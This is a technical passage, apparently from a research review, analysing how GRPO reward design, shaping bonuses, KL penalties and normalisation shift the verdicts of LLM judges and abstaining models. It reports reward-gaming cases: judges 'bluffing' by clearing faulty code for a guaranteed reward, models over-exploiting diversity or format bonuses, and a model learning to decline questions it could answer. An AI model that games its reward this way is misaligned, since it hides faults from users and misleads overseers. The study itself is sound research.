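An answer that hits the length limit before reaching a verdict must also lose any evidence bonus it received, as Grześ's rule requires. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* leaves the potential in place when an episode runs out of time, so its guarantee holds only up to a leftover term. For the two-step judge, that term would be 0.4 for an answer that contains a working input but no verdict, which is more than the reward for a wrong verdict.

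### When each answer gets one total reward

The separate rewards in the table matter only if the training algorithm uses them separately, and ordinary GRPO doesn't. As *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes it, each answer gets one total reward, and the advantage computed from that reward applies to every token (word or piece of a word) in the answer. *Think Twice* (2025) trains a judge of responses this way.

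Suppose a judge gives four answers about one faulty program. Two call it faulty and give an input that exposes the fault, one calls it faulty but gives an input that doesn't, and one calls it correct. If the verdict step takes back the evidence bonus, the total rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The advantages, without dividing by the standard deviation, are +0.25 for each of the first three answers and −0.75 for the last. These are the same as the advantages with no bonus, so the model gets no encouragement to find inputs that expose the fault.

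If accusing answers keep the bonus, the totals are 1.4, 1.4, 1 and 0. The two answers with working inputs now have an advantage of +0.45, while the accusation with the failed input drops to +0.05. The bonus now trains the judge to find evidence, but it does this by changing the totals, which also lowers the clearance's advantage to −0.95.

The safe bonus cancels in this way for every potential that is zero at the end. It adds a constant to the total reward that depends only on the starting state, which for a judge is the prompt. All answers in a group share the prompt, so subtracting the group's average removes the constant. Any evidence bonus that affects ordinary GRPO has therefore changed the objective. The more elaborate safe bonuses that Bahrpeyma reviews don't avoid this. Generalized reward matching, for example, lets a bonus depend on the whole history of an episode, but requires all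 of it to be deducted by the end.

Shaping can have more effect in algorithms that credit each step separately. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts by language-model agents and uses differences in potential to assign credit to individual steps. Even in step-by-step learning, a fixed potential can change how the learner reaches the best policy but not which policy is best. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, adding such rewards produces the same updates as starting with different estimates of each action's value. In the two-step judge, once the judge has a working input, the values of both verdicts are 0.4 lower, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

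An evidence bonus that leaves the best verdict unchanged can still help in practice. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning with neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference. So a designer who uses step-level training might get faster learning from such a bonus. But it would give the finished judge no lasting incentive to choose a proved accusation over an unproved one.

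### A weaker condition that protects the verdict

The theorem keeps the best option the same for every choice a learner makes, in any environment. A judge's designer needs that guarantee only for the last choice, the verdict, and may want the bonus to change earlier ones, such as how carefully the judge searches for evidence. Bahrpeyma describes a related method called action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping. It lets the total bonus depend on what the learner does, but corrects it so that the best actions under the original reward stay best. The correction needs running estimates of the value of each action, which GRPO doesn't keep. With only two verdicts, however, the requirement can be written down directly. The derivation and numbers that follow are worked out from the threshold rule and don't come from any of the papers.

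As before, A and B are the amounts by which the right verdict beats the wrong one on a faulty item and on a sound item. Now add any extra term. Let G be the extra reward that accusing a faulty item earns on average, minus the extra reward for clearing it. Let H be the extra reward that clearing a sound item earns on average, minus the extra reward for accusing it. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{B + H}{A + G + B + H}$$

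provided that A + G and B + H are both positive. This equals the old threshold, B/(A + B), when AH = BG. The condition has a plain meaning. For an item with probability q of being faulty, accusing earns qG − (1 − q)H more extra reward than clearing does, and at the old threshold this difference is zero exactly when AH = BG. So the best verdicts stay the same if, for an item right at the threshold, the extra reward expected from accusing equals the extra reward expected from clearing.

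When a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the condition is G = H. The table below shows whether several terms meet it, again with a 60% chance that evidence against a faulty item is valid.

| Extra term | G | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential that is zero at the end | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for any answer about a faulty item | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for a working input, whichever verdict follows | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
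| Matched bonus: 0.4 for a right accusation with valid evidence, 0.24 for any right clearance | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Evidence bonus of 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.446 |
| Strict evidence gate | −0.4 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Penalty of 0.5 for missed faults | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Unchecked payment of 0.4 for accusing | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

A bonus that depends only on the item's true class doesn't change the best verdict, but it has no effect in GRPO, because every answer in a group is about the same item and so gets the same bonus. A bonus for a working input under either verdict does change the advantages, since answers with working inputs get a higher reward than answers without them, but it gives the judge no reason to accuse. It requires the judge to submit an attempted counterexample even when it clears the program.

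A matched bonus also changes the advantages, and it has to match the evidence bonus on doubtful items, where the verdict could go either way. The 0.24 in the table balances the average value of the evidence bonus over all faulty items. If evidence is harder to find for doubtful items, so that only 30% of it is valid, accusing such an item gains 0.12 rather than 0.24. The threshold for these items is then 1.24/2.36, or 0.525, so the matched bonus tilts the judge slightly toward clearing them.

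The diagnosis mark in Yuan and colleagues' fact-checking reward favors the correct verdict by similar amounts on unsupported and supported claims. On an unsupported claim, accusing with any complete diagnosis earns 0.15 more than clearing with a blank. On a supported claim, a blank earns 0.105 more than a needless diagnosis. If the rest of the reward treats the two verdicts alike, the difference slightly favors accusing, but much less than if only accusations could earn the mark.

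The number of accusations can still change under this condition. A judge that learns to search better will find faults it used to miss, and its q for those items will rise past the threshold. The condition only ensures that any increase in accusations comes from better evidence rather than from a greater incentive to accuse at the same q.

### Recent claims of safe bonuses for language models

Some recent papers on language models appear to offer a bonus that affects ordinary GRPO and still preserves the best policy, but in at least one of them the cited guarantee does not apply. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward a model for solving mathematics problems in ways that differ from its other attempts. They define the potential as the diversity of the text so far, so the differences add up to a bonus for the diversity of the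 finished answer. They cite the theorem as a guarantee that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. But the bonus is the end term, which Grześ showed must be zero for the guarantee to hold.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, make the same argument for a bonus that rewards good reasoning. Their proof subtracts the potential from the value of every state, but this step fails at the final state unless the potential there is zero. No reward can follow the last token, so the final state's value is zero with or without the bonus.

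This reward gives 0 for a wrong answer and between 0.8 and 1 for a right one, depending on the quality of the reasoning. Suppose one style of reasoning is right 95% of the time with a quality score of 0.5, and another is right 90% of the time with a score close to 1. The more accurate style earns 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 on average and the other earns about 0.9, so the bonus favors the less accurate style.

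An experiment by Hu and colleagues also suggests this. When they gave the diversity bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty limited the growth but did not prevent the loss of accuracy. They describe this as the model over-exploiting a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. With one total reward per answer, however, a true potential-based bonus would have cancelled out and had no effect.

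Paying the bonus only on correct answers worked much better. The best version averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 40.7 for a GRPO baseline without the bonus. Zhang and colleagues also improved on correctness-only training by roughly 2 to 4 points. Evidently, a bonus can be useful even without the guarantee.

If only correct answers earn the bonus, a judge can get it for right accusations and right clearances alike, and the bonus favors whichever verdict has the higher average. Suppose a judge trained with Zhang and colleagues' formula had quality scores of 0.8 for right accusations and 0.5 for right clearances. These would earn rewards of 0.96 and 0.90, and the threshold for accusing would be 0.484 instead of 0.5. The shift is small because the bonus is small and both kinds of correct verdict can earn it.

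Other recent work states the end condition correctly. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) requires a final potential of zero and the same discount in the shaping term as in the rest of the reward. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for language-model agents, proves that shaping shifts the objective only by a constant when the final potential is zero. Its experiments set the potential to zero throughout and reward only the quality of the final result.

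## How does the training algorithm turn a payoff gap into a change of verdict?

The threshold rule shows which verdict earns more on average, but not how often a trained judge will give it. Training changes the probability of each verdict, and a small difference in reward could make accusations slightly more common or almost certain. The payoff gap, D, is the average reward for accusing an item minus the average reward for clearing it. In the earlier notation, D = qA − (1 − q)B, so D is positive when q is above the threshold.

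Suppose an item has a 45% chance of being faulty. If only the verdict earns reward, accusing earns 0.45 on average and clearing earns 0.55, so the payoff gap in favor of accusing is D = −0.10. With an evidence bonus of w = 1 and s = 0.6, accusing earns 0.45 × 1.6 = 0.72 while clearing still earns 0.55, so D = +0.17. The worked examples below apply published formulas to invented rewards like these, so their numbers don't come from any of the papers.

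### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many training runs subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts away from the one it started as. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of an answer y, π(y) its new probability and R(y) its average reward, training tries to maximize

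$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Moving a little probability from one answer to another changes this total by the difference between their values of R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). At the best policy no such move helps, so that quantity must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y), as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does with a Lagrange multiplier, gives

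$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this is the only optimum. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from this policy, so every other policy does worse.

Now let h be the probability that the judge accuses and h₀ its value before training. If all accusations of an item earn the same average reward, and so do all clearances, adding up the answers on each side gives

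$$\ln\frac{h}{1-h} = \ln\frac{h_0}{1-h_0} + \frac{D}{\beta}$$

The left side is the log-odds of accusing, which is 0 at even odds. Training therefore moves the log-odds by the payoff gap divided by β. With β = 0.1 and even odds at the start, the judge in the example ends up accusing 85% of the time with the bonus and 27% without it. If it starts by accusing 10% of the time, it ends at 38% with the bonus and 4% without it, so the result also depends on the starting rate. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, finds a similar dependence for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, where the success rate converges to a level that is above the starting rate and depends on both that rate and β.

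A smaller β makes the judge's verdict much more sensitive to the payoff gap. At β = 0.01, the same judge would accuse more than 99.99% of the time with the bonus and less than 0.01% without it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. Real runs often use values this small or smaller. Yuan and colleagues trained their fact-checking judge with β = 0.001, after finding that 0.01 constrained the model too much and 0 let it exploit the format reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the penalty when a rule computes the reward, because the penalty is usually meant to keep the model's outputs in the range where a learned reward model is accurate.

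Without a KL penalty, the formula has no finite equilibrium, so the judge keeps moving toward the verdict with the higher reward until training stops. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates this pressure toward one outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

GRPO's penalty differs slightly from the one in the formula. For each sampled answer, it computes ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the answer's starting probability divided by its current one. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that training with this penalty settles on a different policy from the exponential one. In the example, with large groups and no division by the standard deviation, the judge settles where each verdict's average advantage equals β(1 − ρ). It accuses 79% or 29% of the time, rather than 85% or 27%.

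### When accusations earn different amounts

An evidence bonus makes some accusations worth more than others, so D alone no longer determines the optimum. Summing the exponential formula over each verdict gives

$$\ln\frac{h}{1-h} = \ln\frac{h_0}{1-h_0} + \ln \overline{e^{R/\beta}}_{\text{accuse}} - \ln \overline{e^{R/\beta}}_{\text{clear}}$$

where each bar is an average over the starting model's answers with that verdict. The exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, so a verdict gains when its answers vary in quality. Only differences between answers count here. R(y) already averages over the item's hidden class, so uncertainty about that class adds no variation.

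Suppose that 60% of the judge's accusations come with an input that would break the program if it is faulty, and the other 40% come with an input that never would. The average reward for accusing is still 0.72, but accusations with the first kind of input earn 0.90 and those with the second earn 0.45. At β = 0.1, the best policy now accuses 95% of the time rather than 85%, and nearly all its accusations include the first kind of input. Under a strict gate, accusing earns 0.45 with the first kind and 0 with the second, and the best policy accuses 18% of the time, rather than the 6% that the average payoff alone would give.

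The optimum assumes that the judge has learned to choose its best evidence. As β approaches zero, the optimum depends only on the best available accusation and the best available clearance. But midway through training, the judge still produces poor evidence, and its updates depend on the answers it samples.

### The push from one group

GRPO approaches the optimum in small steps, each based on a group of n answers to the same prompt. Bottman and Oblomkov analyze the case where an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. They treat the verdict as one binary choice and set aside the part of the update that changes the evidence. They prove that the rest of the update moves the log-odds of accusing in proportion to the total advantage of the accusing answers.

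The size of that total takes three steps to work out:

1. An accusation earns D more than a clearance on average. Another answer drawn from the same group is a clearance with probability 1 − h, so the accusation beats it by (1 − h)D on average.
2. The accusation is itself part of the group's average, which shrinks its expected advantage to (n − 1)/n × (1 − h)D.
3. The group contains nh accusations on average, so their expected total advantage is

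$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,D$$

D equals A on a faulty item and −B on a sound one. Over many items that look alike to the judge, D averages qA − (1 − q)B, so training makes the judge more likely to accuse exactly when q is above Elkan's threshold. The factor h(1 − h) affects only how fast the judge changes. It is largest when the judge is undecided and close to zero when the judge nearly always gives the same verdict.

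### Why unanimous groups teach nothing about the verdict

The advantages in a group add up to zero. If all eight answers accuse, their advantages cancel, and the update doesn't directly make accusing more or less likely, even when the rewards differ. For example, if four of the eight accusations on a faulty item have valid evidence, those four might earn 2 and the others 1, for advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, so the update favors better evidence. If all eight answers accuse on a sound item, every answer earns 0 and the update changes nothing, even though every verdict is wrong.

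The next table shows how quickly the signal fades in groups of eight.

| Chance of accusing | Groups containing both verdicts | Expected push, relative to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 36% |
| 1% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

An early shift in verdicts can therefore become hard to undo. With a gate, a judge may learn to clear doubtful items while its evidence is still poor. It then samples few accusations, so it has few chances to practise producing evidence or to learn whether better evidence would make accusing worthwhile.

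Silent groups, in which every answer earns the same reward, are common in practice. *Where Groups Split* (2026) shows that if each answer is right with probability p, a group of G answers is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted usable updates during training with groups of eight and found that prompts in its hardest class contributed to 2.14 steps per run on average, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

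A GRPO run can stop learning when every answer gets the same reward. *CIGPO* (2026) reports this in a run on multi-step question answering, where every answer eventually violated the required format and received −2. By step 200, every group had zero advantage and the policy loss was exactly 0, so the reward could no longer correct the model.

Yuan and colleagues had a related problem with their fact-checking judge, which made no progress in 350 steps when rewarded only for the right label. They blame the low success rate, since five to seven of the eight answers in a typical group earned 0. But a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, still provides a signal. If two of the eight are right, the advantages after dividing by the standard deviation are +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. A better explanation may be that most groups became unanimous. They report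 that the standard deviation of the rewards fell to about 0.05, whereas it is at least 0.33 in any mixed group of eight. If the 0.05 is an average over groups, at most about 15% of groups were still mixed. Graded rewards for reasoning and format let training progress, but they can't directly teach the verdict in a group where every answer gives the same one.

### Collapse onto a sure option

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied an extreme case of lock-in. Their models can answer a trivia question or decline to. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and declining scores 0. By Chow's rule, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). They prove that a model with a separate adjustable log-odds for every question would end up close to this rule when β is small.

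Real models share parameters between questions. If the training set is so hard that answering every question loses reward on average, early updates can make the model less likely to answer any question, including those it would get right. Once it rarely answers, the factor h(1 − h), where h is now the probability of answering, weakens the reward's effect on further updates.

The KL penalty might be expected to pull the model back, but its pull has the same weak point. If x is the current log-odds and x₀ the starting log-odds, the pull is

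$$-\beta\,h(1-h)\,(x - x_0)$$

so it fades along with the push from the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses an idealized update that rescales each step to remove this factor, and there the pull on the log-odds stays at β times the distance. Ordinary gradient training has no such rescaling. The total penalty for becoming unanimous is also small. For a judge that starts at even odds, it is β ln 2, or about 0.0007 units of reward at β = 0.001.

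GRPO's version of the penalty has a stronger effect on a rare verdict on average, but most of that effect comes from the few samples that contain the verdict, so it does little to help a verdict that never appears in the samples.

Che and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose reward. They measured how likely the model was to answer 500 other questions, most of which it could answer correctly. In all three runs, the median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had learned to decline questions it could still answer correctly.

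Matching control runs had no reward signal on the hard questions but were otherwise identical. Their median stayed at 1.000, which is good evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward and penalty gradients were both essentially zero.

The collapse can reverse. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the chance of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, but it recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Yuan and colleagues trained their judge for about 350 steps, which would be too few for a recovery that takes thousands.

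The problem can look like progress on the reward curve, because a model's mean reward rises toward zero as it stops giving answers that lose reward on average. Discarding unanimous groups and sampling new ones, as some versions of GRPO do, doesn't help either. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected push from the reward unchanged per sampled answer. Each step becomes stronger but needs more samples.

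These experiments used question answering, with the first token restricted to "answer" or "decline" and a training mixture built to meet the theory's conditions. The closest case for a judge is a guaranteed reward for one verdict, like the unchecked reward for "correct" that Bottman and Oblomkov used. An ordinary verdict reward guarantees nothing for either verdict, but the factor h(1 − h) still makes it less able to correct a one-sided judge.

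### How division by the standard deviation changes the balance

The analysis so far has left out a step in the original GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can reverse the effect of an evidence bonus.

Suppose a faulty item and a sound item look alike to the judge, which samples four accusations and four clearances for each. On the faulty item, two accusations have valid evidence and get a reward of 2, the other two get 1, and the clearances get 0. The average reward is 0.75, so the accusations' advantages sum to 6 − 4 × 0.75 = 3. On the sound item, clearances get 1 and accusations get 0. The average is 0.5, so the clearances' advantages sum to 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2. Because 3 is larger than 2, the two items together push the judge toward accusing.

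The standard deviation is 0.83 on the faulty item and 0.5 on the sound one. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push toward accusing about 3.6 and the push toward clearing 4.0, so the two items together now push the judge toward clearing.

The table below repeats the calculation for other rewards. In every row, the sound item's push toward clearing is 2.0 before division and 4.0 after it. The last two columns give the share of faulty items at which the two pushes balance, which acts as the threshold for such groups.

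| Reward on the faulty item | Push toward accusing | After division | Threshold | Threshold after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only (accusations earn 1) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.5 for missed faults | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Bonus for every right accusation (all earn 2) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Evidence bonus (2, 2, 1, 1) | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Strict evidence gate (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

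Division cancels the size of a reward whenever the group contains only two reward levels. The missed-fault penalty and the uniform bonus then have no effect on the balance. An evidence bonus creates a third level, and some of the standard deviation now comes from differences among the accusations themselves. In general, if k of n answers accuse, the total after division is

$$\sqrt{k(n-k)} \times r$$

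where r is the correlation within the group between accusing and earning more reward. On the sound item, the verdict fully determines the reward, so the correlation is as strong as it can be, at −1. On the faulty item, varied evidence keeps it below 1. An evidence bonus that only some accusations earn therefore can't favor accusing in this setting, however large it is. Raising it from 1 to 3 would move the threshold further toward clearing, from 0.53 to 0.57. As the judge's evidence becomes reliable, the variation disappears and the threshold returns to 0.5.

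This result depends on the judge accusing both items equally often and on the sound item having only two reward levels. It also covers only the direct effect on the verdict. The bonus still trains the judge to find better evidence, which may lead it to detect more faults.

### What division does when one verdict is rare

Che and colleagues prove a similar result for models that rarely answer. If one response in a group of G answers and earns a nonzero reward while the rest decline and earn 0, the answer's advantage after division by the group's standard deviation is √(G − 1) for a positive reward and −√(G − 1) for a negative one, whatever the reward's size. In a group of eight, a right answer worth +1 gets +2.65 and a wrong one worth −4.5 gets −2.65, so the penalty is only as large as the reward instead of 4.5 times as large.

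The threshold for answering then falls from 0.82 to 0.50, so training encourages the model to answer questions that the reward was designed to make it decline. Che and colleagues checked this by training a small decision layer on top of a frozen language model. Once answers were rare enough, the size of the penalty did not affect how strongly training pushed the model in any setting they tried. This is consistent with Canale's explanation for the weak effect of the fivefold penalty.

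For a judge that rarely accuses, the same arithmetic cancels the effect of an evidence bonus but not that of a strict gate. A lone correct accusation gets +2.65 whether it earned 1 or 2. Under a strict gate, a correct accusation with failed evidence earns 0, the same as the clearances it is compared with, so it does not push the judge toward accusing. The gate's threshold therefore stays at 1/(1 + s), or 0.625 at s = 0.6. If a lone correct accusation with failed evidence earned even a small reward, it would get the full +2.65 and the threshold would return to 0.5.

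### How division reweights items

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, gives extra weight to very easy and very hard items. Bay and Yearick found that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of an update is proportional to σ with division and to σ² without it. Because σ peaks at 0.5 in evenly split groups, squaring it shrinks updates more for the lopsided groups that very easy and very hard items produce. Division removes that extra shrinkage. In Bay and Yearick's collection of mathematics problems, very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with division and 13.9% without it.

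For a judge, this division gives more influence to items on which the judge has almost settled on a verdict, but it can't give any influence to items on which every sampled verdict agrees. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, division scaled up the hardest prompts' updates by about 17% more than the easy prompts', but the hardest prompts still contributed to fewer than half as many steps as the easy ones. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) adds that advantages taken only from mixed groups are biased estimates, and that division rescales this bias without removing it.

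With a symmetric verdict reward, the reweighting doesn't move the threshold for items that look alike, because faulty and sound items have the same standard deviation. The reweighting can still speed up a collapse. Che and colleagues show that in their setting, the average loss from answering shrinks roughly as 1/t² with division by the standard deviation and 1/t without it, where t is training time, until answers become rarer than about one per group. The faster fall means the model stops answering sooner.

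Experiments confirm that division can change where training ends, although the clearest test used a diversity bonus rather than a judge. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) predicted the probability at which a 9-billion-parameter model would settle. With groups of four, the prediction was 0.875 without division and 0.686 with it. A model trained with division settled at 0.695.

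The direction of the shift depends on the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov guaranteed a reward for one verdict, and calculated that dividing by the spread of a group's rewards would favor the other verdict, which needs evidence. When all the evidence in a group is valid, the rewards for it differ only slightly from the guaranteed reward, and dividing by that small spread magnifies the difference. They trained without this division, so the prediction remains untested.

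## What happens when only one of the two verdicts can be proved?

A code judge can prove that a program is buggy but not that it is correct, so when rewards are computed only from checks, a "correct" verdict must be rewarded without proof or not at all. Bottman and Oblomkov found that if the reward for "correct" is too high, the judge stops calling programs buggy, even when it could prove the bug. If the reward for proving a bug is too high, the judge calls about half of all correct programs buggy.

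### A reward computed without the label

Bottman and Oblomkov give a reward of b for "correct" on any program, r for "buggy" with a working counterexample, and 0 for "buggy" without one. (These are the paper's symbols. In the earlier threshold calculation, r was the reward for "correct".) They call a verdict of "correct" on a faulty program a bluff.

Deng and colleagues compute ARBITER's reward from a known verdict, so "Accepted" earns nothing on a faulty program. If ARBITER assigns probability 1 to a program being faulty, any chance of proving it makes accusing the better choice. Without the label, accepting would earn a guaranteed b, so accusing would be better only if its expected reward were higher than b.

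Elkan's rule shows how much the missing label matters. The formula and table here are worked out from that rule, not taken from either paper. Let x be the payoff ratio sr/b, which is the average reward for accusing a faulty program divided by the payment for clearing. Let m be the share of faulty programs that tests miss, so that clearing a faulty program earns mb on average. The threshold for accusing is then

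$$\frac{1}{1 + x - m}$$

| Payoff ratio x | No label (m = 1) | Tests miss 20% of faults (m = 0.2) | Label known (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | never accuse | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The neutral ratio is 2 when there is no label, because clearing a program earns b whether or not it is faulty, and 1 when the label is known. Bottman and Oblomkov studied the no-label case, where every faulty program passes the tests. A developer with decent tests would be somewhere between these extremes and would need a much smaller reward for accusations to keep them worthwhile.

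A designer can't fix the problem for code by setting b to zero, because accusing would then carry no penalty and the judge would have no incentive to clear any program. Setting b to zero is an option only where both verdicts can be proved.

### The tasks

Most of the experiments use a logic task that stands in for code. Each item gives some facts, some rules and a goal in Datalog, a simple rule language, and the model outputs a verdict on whether the goal follows. Suppose p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2, and p4 follows from p3. Then p4 is derivable. If the last rule requires p6 instead of p3, and no fact or rule supplies p6, then p4 is underivable. To prove this, the model lists everything that follows (p1, p2 and p3), and a program checks that the rules add nothing more.

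The verdict "underivable" corresponds to "buggy" and earns r with a valid list. "Derivable" earns 1 with a valid proof and b = 0.6 without one. Bottman and Oblomkov included the reward for unproved "derivable" verdicts to imitate "correct", which cannot be proved. When they set b to zero and rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the model kept giving the right verdict on at least 90% of underivable items.

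They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two versions of this task, with proofs two or three levels deep. Their two code judges were a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coder and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Each faulty function differed from a correct one in one place. Before reinforcement learning, 73.5% of the Qwen coder's counterexamples to faulty functions worked, as did 70.8% of Phi's. A fourth model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could either answer grade-school math problems or say "I don't know".

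### One item at a time

The simplest prediction looks at a single faulty item, where clearing earns b and accusing earns sr on average. Accusing should survive when

$$\frac{sr}{b} > 1$$

This is Chow's rule with the guaranteed reward given for the verdict the designer doesn't want. For the coder, with s = 0.735 and b = 0.3, the reward for a working counterexample would have to exceed b/s ≈ 0.408.

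Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions. In two of them, they first raised s by giving the logic model extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, which they call sharpening. They counted a run as collapsed if the final hit rate was 20% or less, and as surviving if it was at least 60%. For the math model, they used the share of problems it answered instead of the hit rate. The table gives the closest ratios on either side at which every run had the same outcome.

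| Condition | s before training | Ratio at which all runs collapsed | Ratio at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
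| "I don't know" on math | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The ranges for the code models are wide because the runs between 1 and 2 were still recovering from an early fall when training stopped. Most of the range endpoints in the table also come from a single run each, so they don't locate the threshold precisely.

Sharpening gives better evidence that s matters, because it changes s within one model. With r/b fixed at 1.39, sharpening raised the three-level logic model's ratio from 0.92 to 1.07. None of the three runs started from the unsharpened model survived, while all three started from the sharpened model did. But s is not the only thing sharpening changes, since it also settles the model's verdicts on derivable items.

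### How sound items affect the verdict on faulty ones

The single-item comparison leaves out sound programs. Training makes the judge more likely to call these "correct", which is the right verdict. But the same parameters produce the verdict on every program, so an update on a sound program also makes the judge more likely to call faulty ones "correct".

Bottman and Oblomkov call the size of this effect the coupling. They measured it before reinforcement learning by computing how each item's update would change the log-odds of accusing on other items. The coupling is the average effect of sound items on faulty ones, divided by the average effect of faulty items on each other. A value of 0 would mean the judge adjusts its verdicts on the two classes separately, and a value of 1 would mean it adjusts them together, as if one bias controlled both.

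The measured values are all close to 1: 0.89 for the coder, 0.99 for Phi, and 1.03 and 0.98 for the two logic models. So at the start of training, an update mostly changes how readily the judge accuses, whatever it is judging.

One likely reason is that these models give their verdict at the start of the answer. A judge that searched for a counterexample first would have evidence about the program in its context when it chose a verdict, so its coupling might be lower. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test such a judge.

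To predict the direction of a training step, they add up the pushes from both classes. Each item's push again has the factor h(1 − h), so only undecided items count for much. Let W be the sum of this factor over a class, and let B be the amount by which clearing beats accusing on a sound item. Their Proposition 1 states that a step makes the judge readier to accuse faulty items exactly when

$$\frac{\tilde{s}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \text{coupling} \times \frac{W_{\text{sound}}\,B}{W_{\text{faulty}}\,b}$$

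Here s̃ is the success rate of the judge's evidence, weighted toward faulty items on which the judge is undecided, and κ is the pull of the sound items. The proposition holds to first order in the step size, with an average in place of each pair's coupling.

On code, B equals b. The coder starts with about equal weight on both classes (W_sound/W_faulty = 1.04), so κ is about 0.92. Its undecided items are also harder to prove faulty, which lowers s̃ to 0.67. In terms of the plain success rate, the ratio must exceed about 2.1 for the hit rate to rise from the first step.

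A short calculation, which is not in the paper, connects this result with Elkan's rule. Suppose the coupling is exactly 1 and B = b, and let q be the weighted share of undecided items that are faulty. Then 1 + κ equals 1/q, and the condition becomes q > b/(s̃r), which is the threshold for accusing a single item with probability q of being faulty. Early training therefore moves the verdicts on all the undecided programs together, as if they were one doubtful program.

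### The early dip

As training continues, the judge settles on clearing most sound items. Those items then stop shifting its verdicts, κ falls, and the condition approaches the single-item comparison. If a judge's ratio is a little above 1, its accusation rate should therefore fall at first and recover later.

The logic runs followed this pattern. With two-level proofs and ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the hit rate fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. The sound items' pull faded within 11 to 18 steps, but the hit rate in the training samples did not start rising until steps 29 to 34. Part of this delay comes from the optimizer, which averages recent updates and so carries the early ones forward.

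The dip was much deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder's hit rate fell from 66% to 26% by step 10 and to zero by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi's fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200. A developer who stopped either run at step 30 would conclude that the reward had eliminated accusations.

Bottman and Oblomkov checked the explanation by removing the sound programs. They trained the coder on faulty programs alone, again at a ratio of 1.25, so that nothing encouraged it to call a program correct. The hit rate rose to 92% by step 10 and 100% by step 20. But the coder was learning to call everything buggy, and the share of sound programs it called correct fell from 80% to 42%, then 2%, then 0% at step 30.

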